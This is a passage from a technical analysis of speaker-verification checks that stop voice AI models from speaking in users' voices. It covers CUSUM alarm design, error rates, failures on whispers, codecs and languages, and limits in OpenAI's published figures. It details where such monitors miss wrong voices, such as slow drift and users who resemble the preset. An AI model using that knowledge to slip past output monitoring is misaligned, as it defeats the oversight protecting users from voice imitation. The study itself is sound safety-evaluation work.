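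Real errors tend to cluster, which changes these figures. If a voice sounds unusual when it laughs or whispers, several windows in a row may fail the check, but the conversation stops only once. Clustering therefore means that fewer conversations are stopped by mistake at the same false alarm rate per window. The false alarms may also be concentrated in certain preset voices or kinds of speech, and an average over all conversations could hide a serious problem there.

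A single short decision can be far less accurate than this requires, as Burke and colleagues' system shows. They tested it on 17 episodes of the radio programme *This American Life*, with the host as the target speaker. The system joined two half-second chunks for each check, and they scored its decisions for every tenth of a second. It recognized a median of 68% of the host's speech at the looser of two thresholds and 56% at the stricter one. Used unchanged as an output check, it would reject about a third or more of the correct speech. Some of that error comes from finding where each speaker starts and stops, which is easier when the model is the only speaker on the channel, but better windows alone are unlikely to make the system accurate enough.

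The simplest remedy is to stop only after two rejections in a row. With independent errors at 0.1% per window, this would stop 0.06% of 600-window conversations that stay in the correct voice. It also makes the check slower and more likely to miss a wrong voice by chance. If the classifier catches 90% of windows in the wrong voice, it will reject both of the first two only 81% of the time. The rule also ignores how close each score is to the threshold, so a window that barely passes resets the count even if the scores around it were poor.

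### Adding up the scores

A better method adds up how far the scores fall below a chosen level. Gautam names combining scores from consecutive chunks as the natural remedy for the high error rates on single chunks, but leaves it for future work. A standard way to do it is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in industry. Let $s_t$ be the similarity of window $t$ to the preset. The system keeps a running total

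$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+k-s_t)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A score below $k$ increases the total and a score above $k$ reduces it. The total can't fall below zero, so ten minutes of good speech don't build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

As an illustration, let $k=0.5$ and $h=0.6$, and let the scores fall from 0.75 to 0.25 when the model switches to a wrong voice:

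| Window | Score $s_t$ | Change $k-s_t$ | Total $S_t$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last correct window | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | Continue |
| First wrong window | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | Continue |
| Second wrong window | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.50 | Continue |
| Third wrong window | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.75 | Alarm |

With two-second windows that don't overlap, the alarm comes six seconds after the switch if the switch falls exactly between two windows. If it falls inside a window, and that window's score lies between 0.75 and 0.25 in proportion to how much of each voice it contains, the delay is between about 5.4 and 7.4 seconds.

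At these settings, one bad window can't stop the conversation unless its score is below −0.1. A single score of 0.10, perhaps from a laugh, raises the total to 0.40, and two normal windows bring it back to zero. An imitation that lasts only two windows doesn't cause an alarm either, because the total reaches 0.50 and then falls. A user could therefore hear up to four seconds of speech in their own voice without the system recording an error.

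#### Why the method works

The choice of $k$ has a simple justification. Suppose correct scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$, wrong ones follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_1$, and both have standard deviation $\sigma$. The logarithm of how much more probable a score is under the wrong voice than under the right one is then

$$\log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}=\frac{\mu_0-\mu_1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}-s\right)$$

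Apart from a constant factor, this is $k-s$ with $k$ halfway between the two means, here $(0.75+0.25)/2=0.5$. So the running total measures the evidence that the voice has changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts Gary Lorden's proof that, as false alarms become very rare, CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible for a given average time between false alarms. The result applies when both distributions are known. A developer knows the distribution for its preset fairly well but can only guess at the one for a wrong voice, which may be any user's.

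Suppose, again for illustration, that the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $h=0.6$, a standard approximation gives CUSUM roughly 10,000 correct windows between false alarms. A rule that looks at one window at a time could match that false-alarm rate only with a threshold near zero. It would then catch a wrong window about 11% of the time and take nine windows on average, or 18 seconds, to react, compared with about three windows for CUSUM.

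The limit $h$ sets the balance between delay and false alarms:

| Limit $h$ | Correct windows between false alarms | Correct 600-window conversations stopped | Delay after a clear switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Roughly 800 | About half | 4 seconds |
| 0.6 | Roughly 10,000 | About 6% | 6 seconds |
| 0.8 | Roughly 100,000 | About 0.5% | 8 seconds |

All of these figures are illustrative. Each additional two seconds of delay cuts false alarms by a factor of about ten. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because several unusual windows in a row would push up the total together. A developer would have to measure the real false-alarm rate on long recordings of speech in the correct voice rather than rely on the formula.

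*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) shows the same balance on simulated data. The change occurred at observation 500, and CUSUM detected it 60 observations later. A more sensitive setting would have detected it sooner, but would already have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) shows mathematically that CUSUM takes longer, on average, to detect small changes than large ones. With the illustrative settings above, a voice that scores a steady 0.25 triggers the alarm in three windows, one at 0.40 in seven, and one at 0.45 in 13, or 26 seconds. A voice that settles at 0.55 may never trigger it.

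Slow drift can therefore escape a check that works well on sudden switches. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, Moshi's average similarity to its first minute was still 0.560 in the ninth minute. If every window had scored the average, a check with $k=0.5$ would never have raised an alarm. PersonaPlex's average of 0.327 in the eighth minute would have triggered one after four windows. A developer could catch slow drift by adding a second total with a higher $k$ and a much higher $h$, which would take longer to raise an alarm but detect smaller changes.

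Some methods accumulate evidence of a speaker change without a stored reference voice. *Sequence-level Speaker Change Detection with Difference-based Continuous Integrate-and-fire* (2022) adds up a learned measure of speaker difference from frame to frame. When the sum reaches a threshold, the system marks a change of speaker and starts again. This method could detect the switch in OpenAI's "No!" clip. Without a reference for the correct voice, though, it would miss a reply that is in the wrong voice from the first word.

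### What the user hears before the stop

If the user hears each piece of audio as soon as the model produces it, a six-second delay in detection lets them hear six seconds of the wrong voice. Other processing can add to this delay. *A Switching Mechanism for Selecting Environment-Adaptive Personalized Gains in Hearing Aids* (2026) adds up the delays in a detector that combines smoothed scores, speaker verification and a minimum duration. Each stage has to wait for some future frames, and together they need up to 42 frames, or 0.84 seconds, not including the time a real device needs to run the calculations.

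Turn-based systems can often avoid the wait by generating audio faster than it plays. According to OpenAI's *Realtime*, the technical reference for its developer product, the server produces audio "faster than realtime", so the user's device can hold unplayed audio. A classifier on the server can check that audio before the user hears it.

How much this helps depends on when the voice changes. Suppose the model generates $r$ seconds of audio per second, playback starts $b$ seconds after generation, and the wrong voice begins $x$ seconds into the reply. If the check needs $d$ seconds of wrong speech, the alarm comes after $(x+d)/r$ seconds. By then the user has heard this much of the wrong voice:

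$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{x+d}{r}-x-b\right)$$

With the illustrative values $r=3$, $d=6$ and $b=0$, the user never hears a switch that happens three seconds or more into the reply. If the reply starts in the wrong voice, the user hears two seconds of it. Delaying playback by two seconds would prevent that, but GPT-4o takes only 320 milliseconds on average to answer, so the pause before each reply would become about seven times as long.

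Checking ahead also doesn't help if the reply is too short to trigger the alarm. In the earlier example, four seconds of speech in the wrong voice leave the total at 0.50, and the user will hear all of it. The system should carry the total over to the next reply instead of resetting it, so that one more wrong window triggers the alarm.

The server must also be able to withdraw audio it has already generated. In OpenAI's developer product, its ability to do this depends on the type of connection. With WebRTC, which browsers use for calls, or SIP, which telephone systems use, the server manages the buffer of audio waiting for playback and can clear it. With a WebSocket, a plain data connection, the customer's software controls playback. If the server detects a wrong voice, it can stop sending audio, but it relies on the customer's software to discard what has already arrived.

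Full-duplex models probably lose most of the advantage. Moshi computes each 80-millisecond frame of its speech from what the user is saying at that moment, so it can't generate the next six seconds in advance. The same is probably true of GPT-Live-1, although OpenAI hasn't published its internal design. A developer could still delay the output, but a delay of several seconds would ruin the quick exchange that full-duplex models are built for. With these models, some audio in the wrong voice will almost certainly reach the user before a check of this kind can stop it.

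#### What an alarm should do

The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Gautam recommends a strict threshold for telephone agents, because accepting a bystander's remark makes the conversation go wrong, while mistakenly rejecting the caller only means asking them to repeat something. A false alarm from OpenAI's classifier is much more disruptive because it ends the conversation.

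A turn-based system could respond more gently by discarding the wrong audio, going back to the last window in the right voice and generating the rest of the reply again. It should also remove the wrong audio from the model's context, since the model might otherwise continue in the wrong voice. OpenAI's developer product already has a command for user interruptions that cuts a reply at a given point and deletes the unplayed part from the conversation. The system card doesn't describe anything similar for a wrong voice.

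This kind of recovery would let the developer use a much more sensitive check. In the illustrative table, a limit of 0.4 would stop about half of all correct 20-minute conversations, which is too many for any product. If each false alarm caused only a short pause, the same limit would cause about one pause every 27 minutes of speech, and the system would detect a real switch after four seconds instead of six. If the system still detected the wrong voice after one or two attempts, it could then end the conversation.

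## When does a speaker check make mistakes?

A speaker check can miss a wrong voice or flag the correct one. Adjusting the threshold to reduce one error increases the other, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

### The equal error rate

The equal error rate avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of threshold. For a similarity score $s$ and a threshold $\theta$, the two error rates are

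$$M(\theta)=P(s\ge\theta\mid\text{wrong voice}),\qquad F(\theta)=P(s<\theta\mid\text{right voice})$$

As $\theta$ rises, $M$ falls and $F$ rises. The equal error rate is the value at which they are equal. Golębiowska and Syga (2026) measure it in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* by pairing each recording with one by the same speaker and one by a different speaker, then scoring all the pairs. A perfect system has a rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

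If the scores for right and wrong voices follow normal distributions with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{EER}=\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_0-\mu_1}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The scores used earlier to illustrate CUSUM (means of 0.75 and 0.25, standard deviation 0.2) correspond to an equal error rate of 10.6%.

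An output check that stops at the first rejection must raise no more than about one false alarm in 60,000 windows, so it needs a much stricter threshold than the one at which false alarms and misses are equally common. At that stricter threshold, a network with an equal error rate of 1.6% and normally distributed scores misses about 45% of windows in a wrong voice.

The other common measure, the minimum detection cost, is even less suitable for an output check, where nearly all clips come from the claimed speaker. *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (Thakur, Yip and Chng, 2025) calculates it on the assumption that only one clip in a hundred comes from that speaker.

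Equal error rates are still useful for comparing conditions, but they shouldn't be treated as predictions for a product. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) tested 18 public models on 26 sets of comparisons from 11 kinds of deployment, because very low error rates on the standard public tests don't fully describe how a system will perform elsewhere.

### Why a wrong voice gets through

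#### Too little speech after the switch

*FineSpeaker* gives the most detailed recent figures on how clip length affects error, covering eight networks. The table shows equal error rates for ReDimNet-B4, which had the lowest error on full-length recordings, and for ECAPA-TDNN, an older, widely used network. VoxCeleb1 contains mostly English speech and has a standard test (O) and a test with harder speaker pairs (H). CN-Celeb contains Chinese speech.

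| Network and test | Full length | 2 seconds | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet-B4, VoxCeleb1-O | 0.57% | 1.62% | 4.17% | 11.25% |
| ReDimNet-B4, VoxCeleb1-H | 1.46% | 3.01% | 6.44% | 14.55% |
| ReDimNet-B4, CN-Celeb | 7.53% | 13.77% | 17.58% | 23.14% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1-O | 0.98% | 2.88% | 7.41% | 18.61% |

Going from two seconds to half a second multiplies the error on the standard test by about seven. (The Chinese figures are much higher throughout, but the two collections differ in more than language.)

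*PhiNet* partly explains why short clips cause mistakes. A network trained on five-second clips relied heavily on a few dominant speech sounds, which a short clip may not contain. "No!" has only one consonant and one vowel, so if GPT-4o had returned to its preset voice after that word, a check would have had very little speech to analyze.

A network can judge a short moment of speech more accurately if it also processes the speech around it. *FineSpeaker*'s own network had an error of 9.1% on separate half-second clips, but only 4.7% when it used two frames of its output, a far shorter stretch. Those frames came from three-second segments, so the network could have drawn on neighbouring speech. That helps within one speaker's turn, but just after a switch the neighbouring speech is still in the old voice, so the new voice could pass the check for longer.

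Noise further increases the error rate on short clips. In *DAME*, ECAPA-TDNN's error with one second of speech was 4.84% on VoxCeleb1-O but 18.53% on VOiCES, a set of distant recordings in noisy, echoing rooms. The clean figures are the better guide for an output check, which gets its audio directly from the model. The noisy figures matter for comparing the output with the user's voice, because the user's reference audio comes from a microphone that may be in a moving car.

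#### A user who sounds like the preset

The harder VoxCeleb1 pairs give some idea of how a speaker check handles similar voices. With two seconds of speech, ReDimNet-B4's error rises from 1.62% to 3.01% on these pairs.

The errors behind this average are spread unevenly across users. A miss caused by a short clip is partly chance, so the check may catch the imitation in the next window. But if the check misses because the user's voice is similar to the preset, it will probably miss in every window, and accumulating scores over time doesn't help. If a check accepts 1% of strangers as the preset, about 10,000 people in a product with a million users would have almost no protection against unintended imitation, while the rest would be well protected.

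These misses may still do harm, because a user whose voice passes for the preset could notice the change. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared networks' similarity scores with the ratings of 13 listeners, who had judged how alike two speakers sounded on a scale from 1 to 6. For 16,905 pairs of different speakers, the paper measured how closely each network's ranking of the pairs matched the listeners' ranking. Across 35 ways of training a network, the equal error rate was almost unrelated to this agreement, with a rank correlation of only 0.07.

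The training objective mattered far more. Two versions of ECAPA-TDNN had the same equal error rate, 1.47%. Scores from the version trained with a standard classification loss had a correlation of 0.11 with the listeners' ratings, compared with 0.41 for the version trained to place each clip near the average of the same speaker's other clips. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how many independent directions a network uses to separate speakers, with fewer directions giving closer agreement with listeners. Reducing one network's embedding to three dimensions raised its correlation from 0.08 to 0.74, but equal error rates at that size were 13% or more.

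So a network can confuse two voices that people easily tell apart, or distinguish two that people find alike. This means a developer can't identify the users at risk just by listening. The developer would have to score a large, varied set of voices against each preset with the same network that its speaker check uses, and could then drop presets that too many people resemble.

#### Gradual change

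A voice can also drift so slowly that no single window scores below the threshold. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate detection task in *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*. They define speaker drift as a subtle, gradual change in the perceived speaker within one synthetic utterance, and note that it had no standard dataset or test.

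Because real cases are rare and hard to label, they made their own from synthesized speech. The dataset has 128 samples, each 9 to 40 seconds long, in four groups of 32:

- one speaker throughout;
- one speaker with slight changes of speed, pitch or background noise;
- an abrupt change of speaker;
- a gradual change, made by fading one recording into another.

For the last group, they mixed two recordings $x_A$ and $x_B$ over a few seconds,

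$$x(t)=(1-\alpha(t))\,x_A(t)+\alpha(t)\,x_B(t)$$

with $\alpha$ rising steadily from 0 to 1.

One method divides a sample into three segments, computes an embedding for each, and takes the cosine similarity of each adjacent pair. It then gives a language model these two numbers as text, without the audio, and prompts it to judge whether the speaker changed.

They score the answers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of drifting samples caught):

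$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With embeddings from Wav2Vec2, a general speech network, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 90.7% and an accuracy of 89.5%. Claude 4 reached 88.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.9%, DeepSeek-R1 80.0% and Qwen-3 72.7%. A fixed threshold of 0.90 on the two similarities reached 61.7%.

The large gap is measured against a very weak baseline. Half of the samples contain drift, so a program that always answered "drift" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The fixed threshold did worse. The results also list a threshold for each language model, such as 0.96 for GPT-4o. Much of the gain may therefore come from a better threshold rather than from reasoning. A simple rule fitted to one half of the samples and tested on the other would have been a fairer baseline.

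Huang and colleagues also prove that the error probability of a threshold rule is at most $4\exp(-\Delta^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the distance from the threshold to the nearer of the two mean scores. With the CUSUM illustration's values ($\Delta=0.25$, $\sigma=0.2$), the bound is 1.83. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the scores are much better separated.

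A more basic problem is that the dataset's cross-fades differ from the drift in live speech models. During a cross-fade, two people speak at once, whereas a drifting model produces one voice that slowly changes. Comparing neighbouring segments is also a poor way to catch slow drift. The paper is useful mainly for naming the problem, and its scores are weak evidence of how well a check would catch the drift that Kim and colleagues measured over ten minutes.

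Attackers can also try to defeat speaker checks on purpose, and results on accidental errors give no assurance against them.

### Why the correct voice gets blocked

Embeddings reflect more than the speaker's identity. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that a change in speaking style, language or recording conditions can shift the scores.

For this reason, an expressive model is harder to verify. Users ask voice assistants to whisper a bedtime story or sound excited. If the developer made the reference from calm speech, following these requests moves the output away from it. Suppose calm speech in the preset voice scores 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The check then rejects 0.6% of windows. If expressive speech lowers the average to 0.60, the check rejects 16%, although the voice is still the right one. Lowering the threshold would fix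 that but also let through more voices that aren't the preset.

#### Whispering

Whispering is the clearest measured case in which speaker checks make mistakes. The vocal cords don't vibrate during a whisper, so much of what normally distinguishes a voice is missing. Golębiowska and Syga tested several networks on CHAINS, a set of laboratory recordings in which 36 English speakers read the same texts normally and in a whisper. They kept 30% of the speakers for testing. The figures are equal error rates.

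| Network | Normal against normal | Whispered against whispered | Normal against whispered | All styles mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet-B6 | 0.12% | 2.30% | 6.77% | 7.76% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.41% | 2.77% | 10.49% | 13.72% |
| x-vector | 3.32% | 8.48% | 26.56% | 29.93% |
| Golębiowska and Syga's version of ReDimNet-B6 | 0.28% | 1.88% | 5.27% | 8.40% |

The last column, the mixed test, is the most relevant to a product. Its error is higher than in any other column, even though it includes easy pairs in a single style. This is probably because each of the other tests has its own best threshold, while the mixed test uses one threshold for all pairs. The exact values are uncertain with about 11 test speakers, but the pattern holds for every network in the table.

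Most of the error comes from comparing different styles. Based on the third column, a developer might reduce the error by storing a whispered reference for each preset and using it when the output is a whisper. Golębiowska and Syga instead trained extra layers to turn whispered embeddings into normal ones, which helped with whispers but slightly worsened results on everything else.

Background noise increases a speaker check's errors far more on whispers than on normal speech. Moderate noise raised ReDimNet-B6's error from 0.12% to 0.85% on normal speech, and from 2.30% to 25.60% on whispered speech. A speech model that adds the sound of rain to a whispered story might therefore set off a check that neither the whispering nor the rain would set off alone.

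#### Emotion, laughter and singing

In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested how emotion affects 12 speaker-verification networks, using RAVDESS, a collection of emotional speech. The average equal error rate was 8.3% when both clips were neutral, 25.6% when a neutral reference was compared with fearful speech, and 19.1% when both clips were fearful. So a reference in the same emotion would help, but much less than a whispered reference helps with whispered speech.

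These averages overstate the error of a good output check, because five of the 12 networks were not trained to tell speakers apart. Kamel and colleagues also caution that they have not verified how well the clips in different conditions match. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size. In a second experiment, they tested whether the errors from emotion and noise add up. For the networks trained to tell speakers apart, the combined error was on average 0.9 percentage points above the sum of the separate effects, but single combinations ranged from 5.9 points below the sum to 13.9 above it, so a developer has to test combinations directly.

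Laughter and singing probably cause false alarms, because laughter contains few speech sounds and singing stretches vowels and changes pitch far more than talking does. Neither study covers them, and no one appears to have measured how an output check handles either. Any model that can laugh and sing on request would make this easy to test.

#### A change of language or accent

A speaker's voice is also harder for a network to match when the speaker changes language. *On Barriers to Archival Audio Processing* (2025) used a pretrained network to compare recordings of the same speakers and found that similarity dropped substantially across languages. It also suggests that fluency and the closeness of the two languages may affect the result. A preset voice speaking Spanish could therefore score poorly against an English reference, in which case the developer would need a reference for each language.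 Asking the model to put on an accent should have a similar but probably smaller effect, though it seems nobody has measured this for a synthetic voice.

If the check accepts a match with any stored reference, adding references gives unapproved voices more chances to match, just as a longer list of approved voices does. It is safer to select one reference based on the language and style of the current output, although selecting the wrong one can cause a false alarm.

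#### Codec artefacts

All of an end-to-end model's speech passes through its codec, which can make the voice harder to recognize. Thakur and colleagues compressed the VoxCeleb1 recordings with Encodec, a neural codec, and tested three speaker-verification networks on them. One of these, ECAPA-TDNN, had an equal error rate of 0.86% without compression, 1.51% at 24,000 bits a second, 4.12% at 3,000 and 10.29% at 1,500. On the harder pairs of recordings, its error rate rose from 1.85% without compression to 19.46% at 1,500 bits a second.

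Qwen Team's codec uses 2,200 bits a second, in the range where Encodec did badly. It may not do as badly, because a codec's design matters as well as its bitrate. Another codec, DAC, did slightly better at 8,000 bits a second than Encodec at 24,000. When Thakur and colleagues plotted embeddings for 50 speakers, stronger compression spread each person's clips apart and moved different people closer together. The first effect causes false alarms and the second causes misses, so changing the threshold can't fix both.

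A speaker check can also underestimate how much a codec damages a voice. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026) tested one low-rate codec with two verifiers. The equal error rate was 2.4% with a simple verifier based on MFCCs, a traditional summary of the sound spectrum, but 16.1% with ECAPA-TDNN, which showed that much of the speakers' identity was gone. A developer who used only the weaker verifier would have thought the codec harmless.

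### Generated speech

Nearly all of these error rates come from recordings of people. An output check has to work on generated speech, and it isn't obvious whether that is easier or harder.

*Interpolating Speaker Identities in Embedding Space for Data Expansion* (2025) found that clips of one synthetic speaker resemble each other much more than clips of one real person do. If a preset voice is equally uniform, speech in that voice should score consistently high, and the check should raise fewer false alarms. But the finding is about a synthesizer used to make training data. A conversational model also whispers and laughs, and that variation could cancel the advantage.

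A speaker check could miss more wrong voices in a model's output than in a test on recordings. The wrong voice in such a test belongs to a real second person, while in the output it is the model's copy of the user, which may be imperfect and keep some features of the preset voice. The copy could then score between the two voices, closer to the threshold than the user's own recording would.

The choice of embedding network can also change how close generated speech appears to be to a target speaker. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) compared three synthesizers using four kinds of embedding. Two of the embeddings consistently placed one synthesizer's speech further from the target speakers than the others', often by a large margin. The other two placed all three about equally close. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity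 Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) adds that raw similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar genuine clips of the same speaker are.

A straightforward experiment would run a speaker check on a conversational model's own output, some in the assigned voice and some imitating its users. It would report how often the check rejects the assigned voice and how often it accepts an imitation, for clips of one, two and five seconds. No developer or outside group appears to have published such an experiment.

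### Differences between groups of speakers

In ordinary speaker verification, unfairness usually means that the system rejects members of one group more often. *Fair-Gate* (2026) describes how a network can learn to use sex as a shortcut for telling speakers apart. This shifts the scores of men and women differently, so a shared threshold gives the two groups different error rates.

The measured gaps between error rates for women and men are small and hard to interpret. On clean speech, Kamel and colleagues found an average difference of 0.9 percentage points in equal error rate. Three networks had lower error rates for one sex and nine for the other. On noisy speech, the average gap rose to between 1.2 and 4.9 points, but they used only 555 comparisons per sex, against 5,000 for clean speech. With so few comparisons, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.4 points if the true error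 rate were 10% for both sexes. Most of the increase could therefore be sampling error.

An output check that uses the preset rule scores the model's voice, so a user's sex or accent has no direct effect on false alarms. False alarms depend on the preset voice, and a developer can correct them by setting a separate threshold for each voice. The user's choice of language does affect them, because it changes the language the model speaks. OpenAI scored its classifier separately on English and other languages.

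Misses depend on the user. People of the same sex as the preset, and with a similar accent, are more likely to resemble it, so the check probably protects them least. With a single female preset, women would probably have weaker protection. There seems to be no published miss rate by sex or accent for any output check, and results on accented speech can't substitute for one. Kamel and colleagues compared accents through different codecs, but they drew the groups from different collections and warn that such a comparison can't isolate accent.

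## What do OpenAI's published figures show?

The GPT-4o system card of August 2024 contains the only results that OpenAI appears to have published for its speaker check. They come to four numbers:

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

According to these results, the classifier caught every wrong voice in the test. About one in 25 of its alarms was false in English, and about one in 20 in other languages. OpenAI describes this as performance "over a conversation", which suggests that each conversation counts once, however many times the classifier checks it.

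The four numbers for the speaker check are the same in the web and PDF versions of the card, but some other results differ. For instance, the share of spoken answers without unsafe content is 0.93 in the PDF and 1.0 on the web page.

### What the test contained

OpenAI tested the classifier on samples in its other preset voices, on clips in which GPT-4o had used a voice from the prompt, and on "an assortment of human samples". The clips with a voice from the prompt are the closest to unintended imitation, because GPT-4o itself copied a voice it had heard. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these clips it had, or whether they were accidents or testers had deliberately provoked them. Since imitations were rare, there may have been few accidental ones.

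If OpenAI used the four presets that heise counted, the preset samples cover at most 12 ways to replace the right preset with a wrong one, however many clips were recorded. A company that offers several voices also has a reason to make them sound different, so these substitutions were probably fairly easy to detect.

The human samples may also have been easier to reject because GPT-4o didn't generate them. If they were ordinary recordings, they lacked the traces that GPT-4o's audio generation leaves in its speech, and the classifier could have rejected some of them for that reason. An imitation by GPT-4o has the same traces as its normal output, so the classifier would have to rely on the voice.

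Recall over the whole test was perfect, so it was also perfect for each kind of wrong voice in the test. But the overall figure doesn't show how many clips of each kind the test included, and a perfect score on 20 imitations would be much weaker evidence than a perfect score on 2,000.

OpenAI also leaves out the number of speakers and the threshold, and it doesn't say whether it tuned the classifier on the same clips. In a footnote on the web page, it describes the results as a sample across roughly the 20 most-spoken languages, but it doesn't list the languages or give separate scores for them.

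OpenAI's figures also omit the delay before blocking. If the test counts whole conversations, stopping after 30 seconds scores the same as stopping after one, so a user could hear half a minute of their own voice even with a recall of 1.0.

In the text, OpenAI says the system catches 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the assigned voice, but it doesn't define "meaningful". If listeners decided which clips counted before the classifier scored them, the 100% is a real finding. If a clip counted only because a similarity score put it far from the preset, the result is close to circular, because the classifier probably relies on a similar score. Slow drift like the drift Kim and colleagues measured in Moshi might not have counted under either definition.

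Precision depends just as much on conversations in the correct voice, which OpenAI doesn't describe. A test with only calm speech would produce fewer false alarms than one with whispering and laughter. OpenAI's test may have included no singing, since the company had instructed the model not to sing during the limited first release of Advanced Voice Mode.

### What precision hides

Precision depends on the mix of cases in a test as well as on the classifier. Let $\pi$ be the share of test cases with a wrong voice, $R$ the recall, and $F$ the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct conversations that the classifier stops. Precision is then

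$$P=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

and solving for the false-alarm rate gives

$$F=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R(1-P)}{P}$$

OpenAI has published the classifier's precision $P$ and recall $R$ but not $\pi$, the share of test cases with a wrong voice, so nobody outside the company can calculate the false-alarm rate $F$. If half of the test cases had a wrong voice, the false-alarm rate in English was $0.04/0.96$, or about 4.2%. Other values of $\pi$ give very different rates from the same precision. The last column of the table applies the English rate to ordinary use, assuming that one conversation in 1,000 has a wrong voice.

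| Wrong voices in the test | False-alarm rate, English | False-alarm rate, other languages | Alarms that would be right in ordinary use, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46% | 0.58% | 18% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 47.4% | 0.3% |

In the middle row, 100 of 100,000 conversations have a wrong voice, and the classifier stops all of them. It also stops 4.2% of the other 99,900, or about 4,160. Only 100 of some 4,260 alarms are therefore correct, or 2.3%. The same classifier's precision was 0.96 in the test; it is lower here because wrong voices are much rarer in ordinary use than in the test.

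Both shares of wrong voices, half and one in 1,000, are assumptions, so the 2.3% shows how strongly precision depends on how common wrong voices are. It is not an estimate of how the classifier performed in ChatGPT. The 4.2% false positive rate may also be too high. At that rate, the classifier would cut off one in 24 correct English conversations, yet OpenAI warns about needless disconnections only for other languages. Wrong voices may have made up much less than half of the test, or the correct speech in it may have been unusually difficult to classify.

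OpenAI seems to have assembled the test for the purpose rather than measured precision on real traffic, since the test included other presets and human recordings. If the 0.96 did come from real traffic, it would apply directly to ordinary use. With one wrong voice in 1,000 conversations, the classifier would then stop only about one correct conversation in 24,000.

OpenAI's figures must describe whole conversations, as its wording suggests, unless wrong voices were a small part of the test. If the 4.2% were the rate for each two-second window, and errors were independent, a system that stopped at the first rejection would end 57% of conversations in the correct voice within 40 seconds of speech, too many for any company to release it.

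OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how many correct conversations it tested and how many of them the classifier stopped. It addresses a similar problem in its report on the GPT-Live models, where it warns that its scores for unsafe content are "not prevalence weighted", because it built the tests around difficult cases, and that they don't reflect rates in real use. OpenAI gives no such warning with its 2024 figures for the speaker check, which need one just as much.

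### Disconnections outside English

OpenAI writes that its moderation may be too strict in non-English conversations and so may disconnect more of them than necessary. It calls this a product quality and usability issue.

A precision of 0.95 instead of 0.96 hardly explains such a warning. If half of the cases in each test had a wrong voice, the classifier would stop 5.3% of conversations in the correct voice in other languages and 4.2% in English, a difference of about one in 90. Because the published precisions are rounded, the true values could be almost equal or nearly two percentage points apart.

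The gap in false-alarm rates could be larger if the two tests contained different shares of wrong voices. If wrong voices made up half of the English test but three quarters of the non-English test, the non-English precision of 0.95 would correspond to a false-alarm rate of 15.8%, nearly four times the English rate.

An average over many languages can also hide poor results in a few. Suppose the test had equal numbers of conversations in 20 languages, half of them in a wrong voice, and 18 of the languages matched the English rate of 4.2%. The other two could have rates of 15% each without changing the overall precision. OpenAI's footnotes make this explanation likely. In one, OpenAI says that not all languages will perform the same. In another, it reports that when it reused its red teamers' recordings, it found discrepancies between languages in the performance of the "speaker match classifier",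 but it doesn't say how large they were or which languages did worst.

The likely mechanism is that a preset voice scores lower when it speaks a different language from its reference. OpenAI's red teamers also heard GPT-4o speak other languages with a non-native accent, which could shift the scores further, although OpenAI doesn't connect the two observations.

The speaker check probably causes some of the disconnections, but others may have nothing to do with the voice. OpenAI blames its "moderation behavior", which could include the model that looks for harmful language in transcripts. In the PDF, OpenAI attaches the footnote about disconnections both to the non-English row of the speaker results and to a row in another table, on how often GPT-4o wrongly refuses harmless requests.

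OpenAI could reduce false alarms in these languages by lowering the threshold, at the risk of missing some wrong voices. The recall of 1.0 in both groups and the complaints about needless disconnections suggest that it had set the classifier fairly strictly. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent imitation, but the false alarms mainly affect people who speak to the product in languages other than English.

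### Noise and synthesized speech

The card gives two general warnings that affect how far these results apply. The synthesized user speech in many of OpenAI's tests may lack background noise and cross-talk, and in most of those tests OpenAI scored only the words of the answer. The second warning doesn't apply to the test of the speaker check, which requires judging the audio itself. It's unclear whether the first applies, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the user was real or synthetic in the clips where GPT-4o copied a voice.

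OpenAI also reports "anecdotal evidence" that GPT-4o's safety behaviour became less robust when the incoming audio was poor or contained noise or echoes, and when users interrupted the model, whether on purpose or by accident. OpenAI doesn't say which safety behaviours were affected, and it gives no measurements.

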